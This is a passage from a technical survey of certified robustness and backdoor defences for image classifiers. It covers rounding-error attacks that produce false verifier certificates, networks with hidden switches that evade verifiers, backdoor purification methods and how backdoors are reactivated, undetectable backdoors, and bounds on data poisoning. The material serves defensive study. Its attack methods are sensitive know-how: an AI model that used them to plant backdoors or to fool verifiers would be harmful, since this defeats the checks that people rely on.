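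A network can be this insensitive and still score well because test images vary much less than the images people can recognise. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task in which the true class is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always 1/2 or −1/2. Another feature, x₂, is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in general, but in the cleaned-up dataset it matches the class in, say, 99% of examples. A classifier that uses only x₂ then has 99% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.99, because no change of that size reverses the sign of x₂. But a change slightly larger than 0.5 can reverse the sign of x₁, and therefore the true class, without changing the prediction.

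MNIST provides a similar example. The number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8, and changes of 0.4 in pixel values hardly affect that number. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

This failure is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that images of different classes are far apart, because they compared images in the datasets and the altered digits are not in MNIST. To avoid the failure, a distance measure would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program with that measure could classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled example.

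The usual CIFAR-10 radii, 2/255 and 8/255, are probably less affected. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies of much larger changes, in which 25/255 reliably misled people and 32/255 could blend one class into another. But a small radius may not avoid the problem completely. On MNIST, even networks adversarially trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network on the relabelled images, although those images lay outside their threat sets.

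### Rounding errors

The proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers store each value in a limited number of binary digits and round the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. The order of the terms can therefore change a sum, and that order varies between processors and software libraries.

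In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, a verifier designed to settle every case. They darkened MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then searched within the allowed perturbation for an image that the network misclassified when run. They tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the same network, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that contradicted the proof, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Of these 82 cases, 32 came from an implementation that used a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors than the others.

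CROWN, a looser verifier, was safer in this test. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so its loose bounds left room for rounding errors. But when Jia and Rinard chose the weights themselves, they built a network for which CROWN issued a false certificate, and they contradicted that certificate on all five implementations.

Rounding errors can make a calculated certified radius too large. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found changes just inside the calculated radius that altered a model's prediction, without modifying the models or the starting images. They succeeded in more than 50% of cases on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear classifier for MNIST and up to 15% on an MNIST neural network. These rates rely on ordinary software to check that a change is within the radius. When Jin and colleagues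 required the true size of the change to be within it, the rates were lower but still above zero.

Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably prevent these attacks, because the rounding error depends on the number of input features and operations. Jin and colleagues showed that an attack can succeed even after the radius is reduced by 0.1. They propose using rounded interval arithmetic instead, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

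For an ordinarily trained network, false certificates of this kind usually matter little, because a damaging change just inside the certified radius is hardly different from one just outside it, which the certificate never covered. The danger is much greater when an attacker can choose weights that make the rounding errors large.

### Networks that change their behaviour when deployed

Careful rounding makes a verifier's bounds correct for the exact mathematical function. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call this theoretical soundness. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, they proved that it does not guarantee practical soundness, which requires the bounds to contain every output the deployed program can produce. For example, a verifier that computes (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 with 32-bit interval arithmetic needs no rounding, so both bounds equal the exact answer, 1. A device that adds the same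 terms in a different order can output 0.

In an MNIST network, Szász and colleagues hid a switch that reacts to the precision or order of the calculations. Unlike backdoors that respond to a trigger pattern, it needs no special input. The network had 98.11% accuracy in some environments and 0.11% in others. For one of the order-based switches, processing ten images at a time instead of one was enough to change the network's behaviour on some systems.

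They then gave networks with four kinds of switch to eight verifiers, using the first 100 MNIST test images.

| Switch | Verifiers that detected it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 8 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 8 of 8 |
| Order of addition, harder | 4 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 |

The precision switch is the most worrying, because a simple change from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic can activate it. The hardest order-based switch did not activate in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so its practical importance is less clear. They argue that a verifier should detect it anyway, because it is hard to list every order that a complex system might use.

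For this attack, the attacker must control the weights and know something about the system that will run the network. Both are plausible when a company downloads a network from an untrusted source and relies on a verifier to check it. Szász and colleagues offer a partial solution. They proved that interval bounds are practically sound if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier follows it with the same precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier must find the order that gives the most extreme result, and they suspect that this is NP-hard.

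### Programming errors and a formally verified certifier

A correct theorem offers no protection if the program that applies it has a bug. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable faults in a certifier for Lipschitz networks that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had published in 2021:

- The program added 10⁻⁹ to a number to avoid dividing by zero. For layers with very small weights this addition was not negligible, and it made the calculated Lipschitz constant too low.
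- It certified any output in which all the scores were equal, at every radius, although the smallest change could alter such a prediction.
- Rounding could turn an extremely small Lipschitz constant into zero, which also led to a certificate at every radius.

To test the first fault, Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an ordinary MNIST network without meaningfully changing its Lipschitz constants. The certifier reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. They found damaging changes within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had declared robust, out of 10,000 test images.

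The algorithm also lacked a guaranteed upper bound on how far each layer's matrix can stretch a vector. It estimated this stretch by applying the matrix repeatedly to a random vector, which gives a value that approaches the true one from below.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. The replacement calculates with exact fractions and uses Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. Gram iteration starts with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never less than the largest stretch. It then multiplies the transposed matrix by the matrix itself, which squares the largest stretch, and takes the square root of the new Frobenius norm. For a matrix that stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1, the first estimate is √5 ≈ 2.236. One step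 gives √(√17) ≈ 2.031, and another gives about 2.001.

The proof has almost no direct effect on certified accuracy. On networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the verified program's certified accuracy was at most 0.22 percentage points below the original certifier's. The verified program needs much more computation, however. Calculating the Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, although each prediction afterwards took about 8 milliseconds.

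A developer who insists on verified code currently gives up far more accuracy through the restriction to simple networks than through the proof. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its CIFAR-10 network had 57.7% clean accuracy, and 35.95% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.141. The best network with an unverified certifier had 78.1% certified accuracy at the same radius, and the most advanced Lipschitz networks have clean accuracy about 30 points above that of the program's network.

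### Certificates that account for rounding

The verified program uses exact arithmetic, but the network it certifies still rounds its calculations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether this rounding could produce false certificates. A Lipschitz bound usually overstates how much the scores can change, and the excess might have been large enough to cover the rounding errors.

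Murray found false certificates for all three of Tobler and colleagues' networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the standard radii.

The result changed when Murray altered the weights to add large constants inside the network and subtract their effect at the end. This leaves the exact function almost unchanged but greatly increases the rounding errors. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% clean accuracy, and the verified program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius. Murray found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. Similarly altered networks had 204 contradicted certificates (2.5%) on Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. These are minimum figures because the search could have missed others.

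Murray's solution adds two terms to the Lipschitz check. It certifies an image only if, for every rival class,

computed margin − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at the image itself, and E₂ limits it at every image within the radius. The check needs both because it compares two rounded calculations. In the two-unit network, with L = 2 and a Euclidean radius of 0.2, the margin of 0.5 leaves 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for rounding errors. The certificate is valid if E₁ and E₂ add up to less than that.

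The limits E₁ and E₂ assume the worst rounding in every layer, so they can be much larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, a developer can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic and use the measurements to get tighter limits that are still sound. The table gives certified accuracy for 32-bit networks.

| Network | Euclidean radius | Ignoring network rounding | Worst-case limits | Limits with 64-bit measurements |
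|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

Clean accuracy stays the same because the check does not alter the network. The loss of certified accuracy is small except on CIFAR-10, where the worst-case limits remove more than half of it and the measurements recover most of the loss. Network size does not explain this, because certified accuracy fell only from 75.37% to 74.54% for a network with the same architecture that recognises handwritten characters. Murray attributes the difference to the input, since the limits on rounding error grow with the length of the input vector, and CIFAR-10 images are long vectors with a small certified radius.

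Numerical precision matters more than any of these refinements. Accounting for rounding removed no certificates on any network in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the check certified nothing. The method calculates the CIFAR-10 network's Lipschitz constants in about 20 seconds instead of 19 hours, and checks each image in 2 to 16 milliseconds.

The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, but it certified nothing at the standard radii on the deliberately altered networks. Its bounds hold for any order of addition within a layer, so for fully connected networks at a known precision they also address the order-dependence that Szász and colleagues exploited. They do not cover specialised hardware routines that depart from standard rounding. A proof checker has confirmed the theory, but the program that applies it is ordinary Python code, which could contain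 bugs like those Tobler and colleagues found. The code of their own certifier is verified, but it ignores rounding in the network.

### Evidence from deployed use

These studies attacked research models, mostly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and none reports an attack on a certified model in everyday use. A brief search found no published record of certified models in deployment, although companies may use them without saying so. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certification still faces major obstacles to meaningful deployment. They say that practitioners lack clear criteria for choosing a certification scheme, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more protection than a certificate provides.

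The experiments therefore show which failures are possible, but not how often attackers would exploit them. The lack of reported incidents is not evidence that certificates work in practice, because there may be few deployed models to attack and a spoofed certificate could make a successful attack harder to notice.

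## Bounding the risk from a hidden backdoor

A backdoored model classifies images normally unless they carry the attacker's secret trigger, so tests on clean images do not reveal the backdoor. A robustness certificate does not rule it out either, because the trigger may change an image by more than the certified radius.

Wei and colleagues designed Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) to remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger or the target class. SAU produces a purified model by training the suspect model further on the defender's small set of clean images. In most of their experiments, this set was 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, which is too few to train a good new model.

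### Deriving the bound

The backdoor risk is the share of images from outside the target class that the purified model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. SAU starts from the common objective,

clean risk + λ × backdoor risk,

where the clean risk is the error rate on unmodified images, and replaces the backdoor risk with an upper bound. To derive the bound, Wei and colleagues assume that the threat set around each image contains the version with the trigger.

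The simplest bound is the adversarial risk, which is the share of images that the purified model gets wrong under at least one change in the threat set. A trigger that makes the model assign an image to the target class is one such change, so the backdoor risk cannot exceed the adversarial risk.

This bound is very loose. When Wei and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training to purify a model on TinyImageNet, the two risks differed by 96.41 percentage points. Most of the changes that fooled the purified model were unrelated to the backdoor, and training against them lowered clean accuracy.

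The suspect model helps to identify the changes that matter. Wei and colleagues call a changed image a shared adversarial example if the suspect model and the purified model both assign it to the same wrong class. Suppose the trigger works on a particular image in the suspect model, which therefore predicts the target class. If the trigger still works after purification, the purified model predicts the target class too. The image with the trigger is then a shared adversarial example. So if the trigger works on every image in the suspect model,

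backdoor risk ≤ shared adversarial risk ≤ adversarial risk.

The trigger may fail to fool the suspect model on some images. For those images, the full theorem counts every change that fools the purified model, whether or not it also fools the suspect model.

Consider ten clean images from outside the target class, and suppose that the trigger works on all ten in the suspect model.

| Images | Purified model's prediction with the trigger | Changes in the threat set that fool the purified model |
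|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | target class | the trigger, which also fools the suspect model |
| 3 | correct | another change that gives both models the same wrong prediction |
| 4–6 | correct | only changes on which the two models disagree |
| 7–10 | correct | none |

The backdoor risk is 0.2, the shared adversarial risk is 0.3 and the adversarial risk is 0.6. Ordinary adversarial training would also target the errors on images 4 to 6, which the trigger cannot cause.

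The difference matters because the threat set has to be large enough to contain the trigger. Wei and colleagues let every pixel value change by up to 0.2, while the certified training benchmarks use a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart, so their threat sets overlap at the larger radius, and no classifier can be correct on every point in both. The shared adversarial risk can still be zero, because the purified model only has to avoid repeating the suspect model's errors.

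### From the bound to a training loss

Before training, Wei and colleagues make four approximations:

1. They treat the trigger as if it worked on every image in the suspect model. The resulting risk can miss an image on which the trigger failed before purification but works afterwards. The error is at most the share of images on which the trigger originally failed, or about 5 percentage points if the attack success rate was 95%.
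2. They include images from the target class, because they do not know which class it is. If a tenth of the images belong to it, the average over all images can be as low as 0.9 times the average over the others. Dividing by 0.9 would restore the bound.
3. They replace counts of errors with smooth losses. For the clean risk they use cross-entropy. For a changed image that the suspect model misclassifies, the loss is −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the purified model gives to the suspect model's prediction.
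4. They estimate the worst change in the threat set with a five-step attack.

The loss in the third approximation is 2.30 at p = 0.9 and 0.05 at p = 0.05. With ten classes, the purified model can repeat the suspect model's error when p is barely above 0.1, where the loss is about 0.105. The average loss can therefore be lower than the error rate it replaces. Multiplying the loss by 9.5 would restore an upper bound on the error rate for the images the attack found.

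No such correction exists for the attack. It may miss the trigger completely, and the loss it finds can then be far below the true maximum, so this approximation removes the guarantee. Strictly speaking, the first approximation also removes it, because the defender cannot measure how often an unknown trigger originally worked, but the error is small for an effective backdoor.

The attack searches for image changes that make both models wrong and bring their predictions close together. SAU then updates the purified model to reduce its loss on both clean and changed images, and repeats the two steps. Certified training methods that use an unsound loss, such as SABR, get their guarantee from a verifier run after training. SAU has no verification step, so the evidence that it works comes from tests with known triggers.

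### Seven attacks

Wei and colleagues tested SAU on 18-layer networks into which they had planted backdoors by poisoning 10% of the training images. The attacks use different triggers:

- BadNets puts a small fixed patch on the image.
- Blended mixes in a fixed picture at 20% strength.
- Input-Aware generates a different trigger for each image.
- LF adds a smooth pattern without fine detail.
- SIG adds a wave pattern, but only to training images of the target class, so every label remains correct.
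- SSBA hides a different, barely visible pattern in each image.
- WaNet warps the image slightly.

The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent. Wei and colleagues did not run SIG on TinyImageNet, where no single class makes up 10% of the images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after | TinyImageNet before | TinyImageNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 / 95.03 | 89.31 / 1.53 | 56.23 / 100.0 | 51.52 / 0.53 |
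| Blended | 93.47 / 99.92 | 90.96 / 6.14 | 56.03 / 99.71 | 50.30 / 0.06 |
| Input-Aware | 90.67 / 98.26 | 91.59 / 1.27 | 57.45 / 98.85 | 54.11 / 0.33 |
| LF | 93.19 / 99.28 | 90.32 / 4.18 | 55.97 / 98.57 | 52.65 / 0.97 |
| SIG | 84.48 / 98.27 | 88.56 / 1.67 | – | – |
| SSBA | 92.88 / 97.86 | 90.84 / 1.79 | 55.22 / 97.71 | 51.85 / 0.11 |
| WaNet | 91.25 / 89.73 | 91.26 / 1.02 | 56.78 / 99.49 | 54.65 / 85.75 |
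| Average | 91.04 / 96.91 | 90.41 / 2.51 | 56.28 / 99.06 | 52.51 / 14.62 |

On average, SAU lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 points on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-10 average includes a gain of 4.1 points for SIG; without SIG, the average loss is 1.4 points. SIG's backdoored model was unusually inaccurate. Its training data probably contained no images of the target class without the trigger, since this class makes up exactly 10% of the dataset.

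These losses are much smaller than those of certified training, but SAU has an easier task. It only has to change the predictions that the suspect model gets wrong in a particular way, and it provides no guarantee about the result.

SAU also worked when the attacker had poisoned more of the data. With half of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned by BadNets, it reduced attack success from 98.39% to 2.31% and raised clean accuracy from 83.61% to 86.93%.

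### The combined score

Wei and colleagues also combine the two measurements into a single score,

score = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1)/2.

Both drops are fractions between 0 and 1, and an increase counts as a drop of zero. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 95.03% to 1.53%, a drop of 0.9350. Clean accuracy fell from 91.32% to 89.31%, a drop of 0.0201. The score is (0.9350 − 0.0201 + 1)/2, or 95.74%. A defence that changes neither rate scores 50%.

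SAU's average score on CIFAR-10 was 96.52%, against 89.61% for the best of the six other defences compared. But the score weights a point of clean accuracy the same as a point of attack success, which may not match the developer's priorities. For example, a pruning defence called ANP scored 93.61% against the BadNets backdoor on TinyImageNet. It removed the backdoor completely but lowered the model's clean accuracy from 56.23% to 43.45%, a loss of almost a quarter of its correct answers.

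The score also doesn't measure how accurately the purified model classifies triggered images. SAU accepts any prediction that differs from the suspect model's error, so the purified model can still be wrong. After SAU removed the Blended backdoor on TinyImageNet, the model assigned only 0.06% of triggered images to the target class but classified just 25.27% correctly, compared with 50.30% of unmodified images. On a dataset of German traffic signs, networks with another architecture, VGG19, classified 96.04% of unmodified images correctly after SAU but only 39.85% of triggered ones. An attacker who only wants the model to misread a sign could therefore still use many of the old triggers.

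### Does the tighter bound save accuracy?

Wei and colleagues tested the parts of SAU separately on TinyImageNet. They either searched for shared adversarial examples or ran an ordinary attack on the purified model. They then trained the purified model either to disagree with the suspect model's errors or to classify the changed images correctly. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success after 20 passes through the clean data, averaged over five runs.

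| Search | Training target | BadNets | LF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared examples | disagree with the suspect model | 50.60 / 0.27 | 51.31 / 0.72 |
| Shared examples | correct class | 37.21 / 0.30 | 36.68 / 0.17 |
| Ordinary attack | disagree with the suspect model | 53.05 / 28.57 | 52.57 / 68.65 |
| Ordinary attack | correct class | 46.66 / 2.48 | 46.69 / 13.68 |

The last row shows ordinary adversarial training, which lowered clean accuracy by more than 9 points for both attacks. SAU lowered it by 5.6 points for BadNets and 4.7 for LF, and removed the backdoors more completely.

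The search mainly determines whether the backdoor disappears, and the training target determines how much accuracy the model keeps, so removing the backdoor while preserving accuracy depends on both. Training the model to classify shared examples correctly removed both backdoors but lowered accuracy by about 19 points, probably because many of these heavily changed images are hard to recognise.

In certified training, a tighter bound often gave a worse network because its loss was harder to minimise. SAU's tighter bound did not have this effect in this test. However, the two settings differ because SAU tightens its bound by ignoring errors that are irrelevant to the backdoor, and it never calculates a sound bound on the remaining errors.

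### I-BAU and the neural polarizer

I-BAU, an earlier defence, searches for one change that fools the model on as many images as possible, then trains the model to resist it. If the attacker adds the same pattern to every image, and that pattern lies in the threat set, the share of images on which the worst single change fools the model is also an upper bound on the backdoor risk. This bound is at most the adversarial risk, because adversarial risk allows a different change for each image. In the ten-image example, if the worst single change fooled the purified model on four images, I-BAU's bound would be 0.4, between the backdoor risk of 0.2 and the adversarial risk of 0.6.

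Simply alternating between the search and the training was unstable, so I-BAU uses an implicit hypergradient, which accounts for how the worst pattern shifts when the model's weights change.

The bound does not apply if the trigger varies from image to image, which may explain why 63.36% of attacks with the Input-Aware trigger still succeeded after I-BAU on CIFAR-10. But whether the trigger varies does not fully predict the outcome. I-BAU worked on CIFAR-10 against WaNet, whose trigger also varies, and it failed on TinyImageNet against the fixed BadNets patch, with 98.31% of attacks still succeeding.

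*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) retested both defences on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks, six of which also appear in Wei and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives average clean accuracy and attack success.

| Test | Undefended | I-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 91.04 / 96.91 | 88.87 / 15.32 | 90.41 / 2.51 |
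| Wei and colleagues, TinyImageNet | 56.28 / 99.06 | 52.62 / 84.18 | 52.51 / 14.62 |
| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.91 / 99.64 | 86.78 / 33.77 | 83.82 / 9.96 |

SAU removed more of the backdoors than I-BAU in every test, but in the newer test it lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points, about ten times the loss that Wei and colleagues measured. The choice of attacks explains only part of this difference, because for BadNets alone the loss was 5.2 points in the newer test and 2.0 in the original. The networks and training settings also differed, so it is hard to predict how much accuracy a new model would lose with SAU.

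The neural polarizer inserts a small linear layer between two layers of the suspect model and trains only this new layer, so that it filters out the trigger's features and lets the others through. The original version worked worse when the defender guessed the wrong target class. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) avoids the guess by adapting the filter to the class the suspect model predicts for each image. If the trigger has activated the backdoor, that prediction is the target class.

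In the theory behind SAU, Wei and colleagues proved that a defender who knows the target class can tighten the bound by counting only errors that lead to that class. In the ten-image example, if the shared error on image 3 leads to a class other than the target, the bound falls from 0.3 to 0.2, which is the exact backdoor risk. As with SAU, a low attack success rate after filtering is measured on known triggers and does not certify the model against others.

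### Where SAU fails

SAU reduced WaNet's attack success on TinyImageNet only from 99.49% to 85.75%. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the size of the trigger. WaNet's warping changed the most affected pixel value by 0.348 on average, above the search limit of 0.2. On CIFAR-10, where SAU succeeded, the average was 0.172. When the trigger lies outside the threat set, the backdoor risk can be higher than the adversarial risk, so even calculating the bound exactly would give no protection.

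A defender could raise the limit, but does not know how large the trigger is. A larger threat set also contains more changes unrelated to the backdoor. Wei and colleagues suggest searching several kinds of change instead, such as warps and changes to individual pixels.

The assumption does not explain all of the results. SAU removed the BadNets backdoor on both datasets, even though BadNets uses a white patch that changes any dark pixel beneath it by far more than 0.2. Training against smaller changes must have also weakened the model's response to the patch. This effect is useful in practice, but it does not follow from the theorem.

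SAU can also fail to remove a trigger from one network when it succeeds on another. When the attacker poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 images with SIG, SAU reduced attack success to 0.97% on the 18-layer network but only to 73.47% on VGG19. Both experiments used the same type of wave pattern, so trigger size is unlikely to explain the difference. SAU's search may have missed the relevant changes on VGG19, or its training may not have removed their effect.

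Poisoning fewer images sometimes made a backdoor harder to remove. On TinyImageNet, the LF attack's success rate after the SAU defense was 0.97% when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images, but 44.27% when the attacker had poisoned 5%. Low attack success in a benchmark is therefore limited evidence about an unknown attack, even one of a familiar type.

### Backdoors that return after purification

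A backdoor can also remain in the weights when the attack success rate is low. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested five purification methods, including I-BAU. All five reduced attack success to a low level, but brief further training on data that included a few triggered images restored the backdoor. For two of the leading methods, attack success recovered by about 82% and 85% on average.

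The same training had little effect on models that had never contained the backdoor, so the purified models were relearning something that purification had left behind rather than learning a new backdoor from a few examples.

After a model has been purified to remove a backdoor, an attacker who cannot retrain it can still reactivate the backdoor by adding small changes to triggered images. Min and colleagues found that such changes raised attack success on purified models by 66.13 percentage points on average but did not work on clean models. When they designed the changes for one purification method and tested them on models purified with others, attack success averaged 32.1%.

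To find out why the backdoors return, Min and colleagues examined models made by averaging the backdoored and purified weights in different proportions. With most purification methods, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the average. With exact purification, in which the defender has the real trigger and trains on triggered images with correct labels, attack success stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the average.

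The bound in SAU applies to one fixed set of weights, so it does not limit the risk after further training. This matters when a company purifies a downloaded model and then fine-tunes it on data that an attacker may have influenced.

Min and colleagues' remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), computes each training gradient at a model slightly closer to the backdoored one and applies it to the purified model. This pushes the purified weights further from the backdoored ones. The defender doesn't have the trigger, so PAM trains on an estimate of it from another method. After further training, average attack success was between 3.7% and 5.0% on CIFAR-10, across four combinations of network and poisoning rate, and 7.48% on TinyImageNet. Purification lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 points on TinyImageNet.

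### A more thorough way to unlearn

Zhu and colleagues tested SAU and PAM against a wider range of attacks. Some of these attacks make the features of triggered images similar to those of clean images, which makes it harder to remove the backdoor without damaging normal predictions. They also proposed a new defence, BI-BAU, and compared it with exact purification. The table gives averages over ten attacks on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network.

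| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success after purification | After further training | After query-based reactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32 | 97.00 | – | – |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 | 45.74 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 | 30.72 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 | 5.75 |
| Exact purification | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 | 1.47 |

Zhu and colleagues define complete unlearning as producing a model that gives the same outputs as one that never had the backdoor, on both clean and triggered images. They consider a changed image most useful for training if it works like a real triggered image, meaning that the backdoored model assigns it to the target class but a clean model would still classify it correctly.

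The defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU uses the partly purified model in its place and alternates between two steps:

1. It searches for changed images that fool the backdoored model but that the current model still recognises. The search also favours changes that move the image's internal features in the direction in which the backdoored model's last layer differs from the current one.
2. It trains the current model to classify these images correctly. One penalty protects the weights that matter for clean images, and another encourages change in the weights that matter for the backdoor.

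As the current model improves, it becomes a better substitute for the clean one, and the search should find images closer to real triggered ones. SAU instead looks for images that fool both models. The results in the table are for the version of BI-BAU that can be run without knowing the target class.

BI-BAU lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points, about as much as SAU did, but the backdoors in its purified models were much harder to reactivate. Exact purification lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, so a defender who could reconstruct the trigger perfectly might avoid roughly half of BI-BAU's loss.

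Further training still partly restored some backdoors, and attack success was then 33.77% for SIG and 20.92% for Narcissus, another attack that keeps the labels correct. Clean accuracy also fell more on a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It fell from 95.17% to 87.11% on average, and by 22 points for the Blended attack. Further training of the transformers raised average attack success from 5.40% to 19.30%.

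BI-BAU gives no upper bound on the backdoor risk. Its theory assumes that the network's outputs change almost linearly with its weights during training, which is only an approximation for practical networks. Like SAU, BI-BAU also relies on a search. The evidence that it removes backdoors more thoroughly is therefore experimental and covers only the attacks and reactivation methods that Zhu and colleagues tried.

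### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. In one construction, the attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature to the model. Using a secret key, the attacker can slightly change any input so that it contains a valid signature, which makes the model give the prediction the attacker wants. Someone without the key who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor.

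A person who can read the weights might notice the signature check. But for some simple networks with random hidden features, the paper also describes backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. The attacker plants them by choosing the supposedly random features in a special way.

A search such as SAU's may still find ordinary adversarial examples in one of these models. But it cannot reliably reveal the backdoor, because the search is efficient and the proof rules out any efficient test for the backdoor. A low estimated risk is therefore no evidence that the model is free of such a backdoor.

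The proof also limits sound bounds that are fast to compute. Suppose the threat set contains the trigger and the trigger works on every image. The true backdoor risk is then 1, so any sound bound on it must be at least 1. If a fast calculation gave a clearly lower value for honest models of the same kind, it could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the proof rules out. The calculation must therefore give about 1 for almost all honest models too, which makes it useless for checking a model as delivered.

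A defender can still retrain the model. If a sound upper bound on the retrained model's worst-case risk is low, few images can have a working trigger in the threat set, whatever the attacker did earlier. The proof for simple networks does not show that their hidden backdoors would survive such retraining. But the defender would need certified training at a radius large enough to contain the trigger, using only a small set of clean images. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, certified training lowered clean accuracy by about 37 points even with the full training set, and SAU's search limit is more than six times that radius.

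## Bounding the harm from poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter the training data may try to lower a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs instead of planting a trigger. The hidden risk is then the model's error on clean data, which the defender cannot measure if every available example may be poisoned.

### A bound on the loss after outlier removal

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, considered an attacker who adds q × n poisoned examples to a training set of n clean ones, and who knows both the clean data and the defender's method. The defender discards outliers and trains a linear classifier on the rest. A sphere filter removes examples far from the average of their class. A slab filter measures this distance only along the line that joins the two class averages.

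The test loss is then approximately at most

the minimum over all models of (average clean loss + q × largest loss on any example that passes the filter).

This has the form of the common objective, with λ = q. The argument is:

1. The test loss is close to the average loss on the clean training examples.
2. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poisoned examples can only increase the total.
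3. Training minimises this total, so the trained model's total is no higher than any other model's.
4. For any model, the average loss on the poisoned examples that pass the filter is at most the largest loss on any example that passes.

The bound depends on three assumptions. The dataset must be large enough, and the model regularised enough, for training and test loss to agree (step 1). The filter must not discard clean examples that matter to the model (step 3). Training must also find the best model, which is realistic for a linear classifier with a convex loss but not for a neural network.

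For example, suppose the clean examples are x = 1 with label 1 and x = −1 with label −1. The score is w × x, and the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − label × score). If the filter keeps examples within 0.5 of their class average, the worst example an attacker can add is x = 0.5 with label 1. At w = 2, this example and the clean ones all have zero loss, so the bound is 0 however many examples the attacker adds. If the filter keeps examples within 1.5, the attacker can use x = −0.5 with label 1. The best w is now 1, the poisoned example has a loss of 1.5, and the bound is 1.5q, or 0.045 at q = 3%. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate is at most 4.5%.

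The algorithm that computes the bound also produces an attack. At each step, it finds the highest-loss example that passes the filter, adds it to the attack, and updates the model on the clean data and that example. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that, for a fixed filter and a convex loss, the gap between the bound and the loss this attack causes on the clean and poisoned data combined shrinks as the number of poisoned examples grows.

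They first tested a filter that uses the true class averages. On two image tasks, telling handwritten ones from sevens and dogs from fish, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%, even with q = 30%. The certified limits on the error were 7% and 10%. But on film reviews from IMDB, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have almost 90,000 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker more ways to poison the data without being filtered out.

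A real defender has to estimate the class averages from the poisoned data. At q = 30%, the attacker could shift these averages enough to rotate the slab and place examples far outside the original limits. The error on ones and sevens rose to 40%, compared with the 7% bound for the fixed filter. This task remained provably safe when at most 5% of the data was poisoned. Computing the bound requires clean data, so a developer can use it to compare filters during design but not to certify a model trained on untrusted data.

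### Attacks that pass the filters

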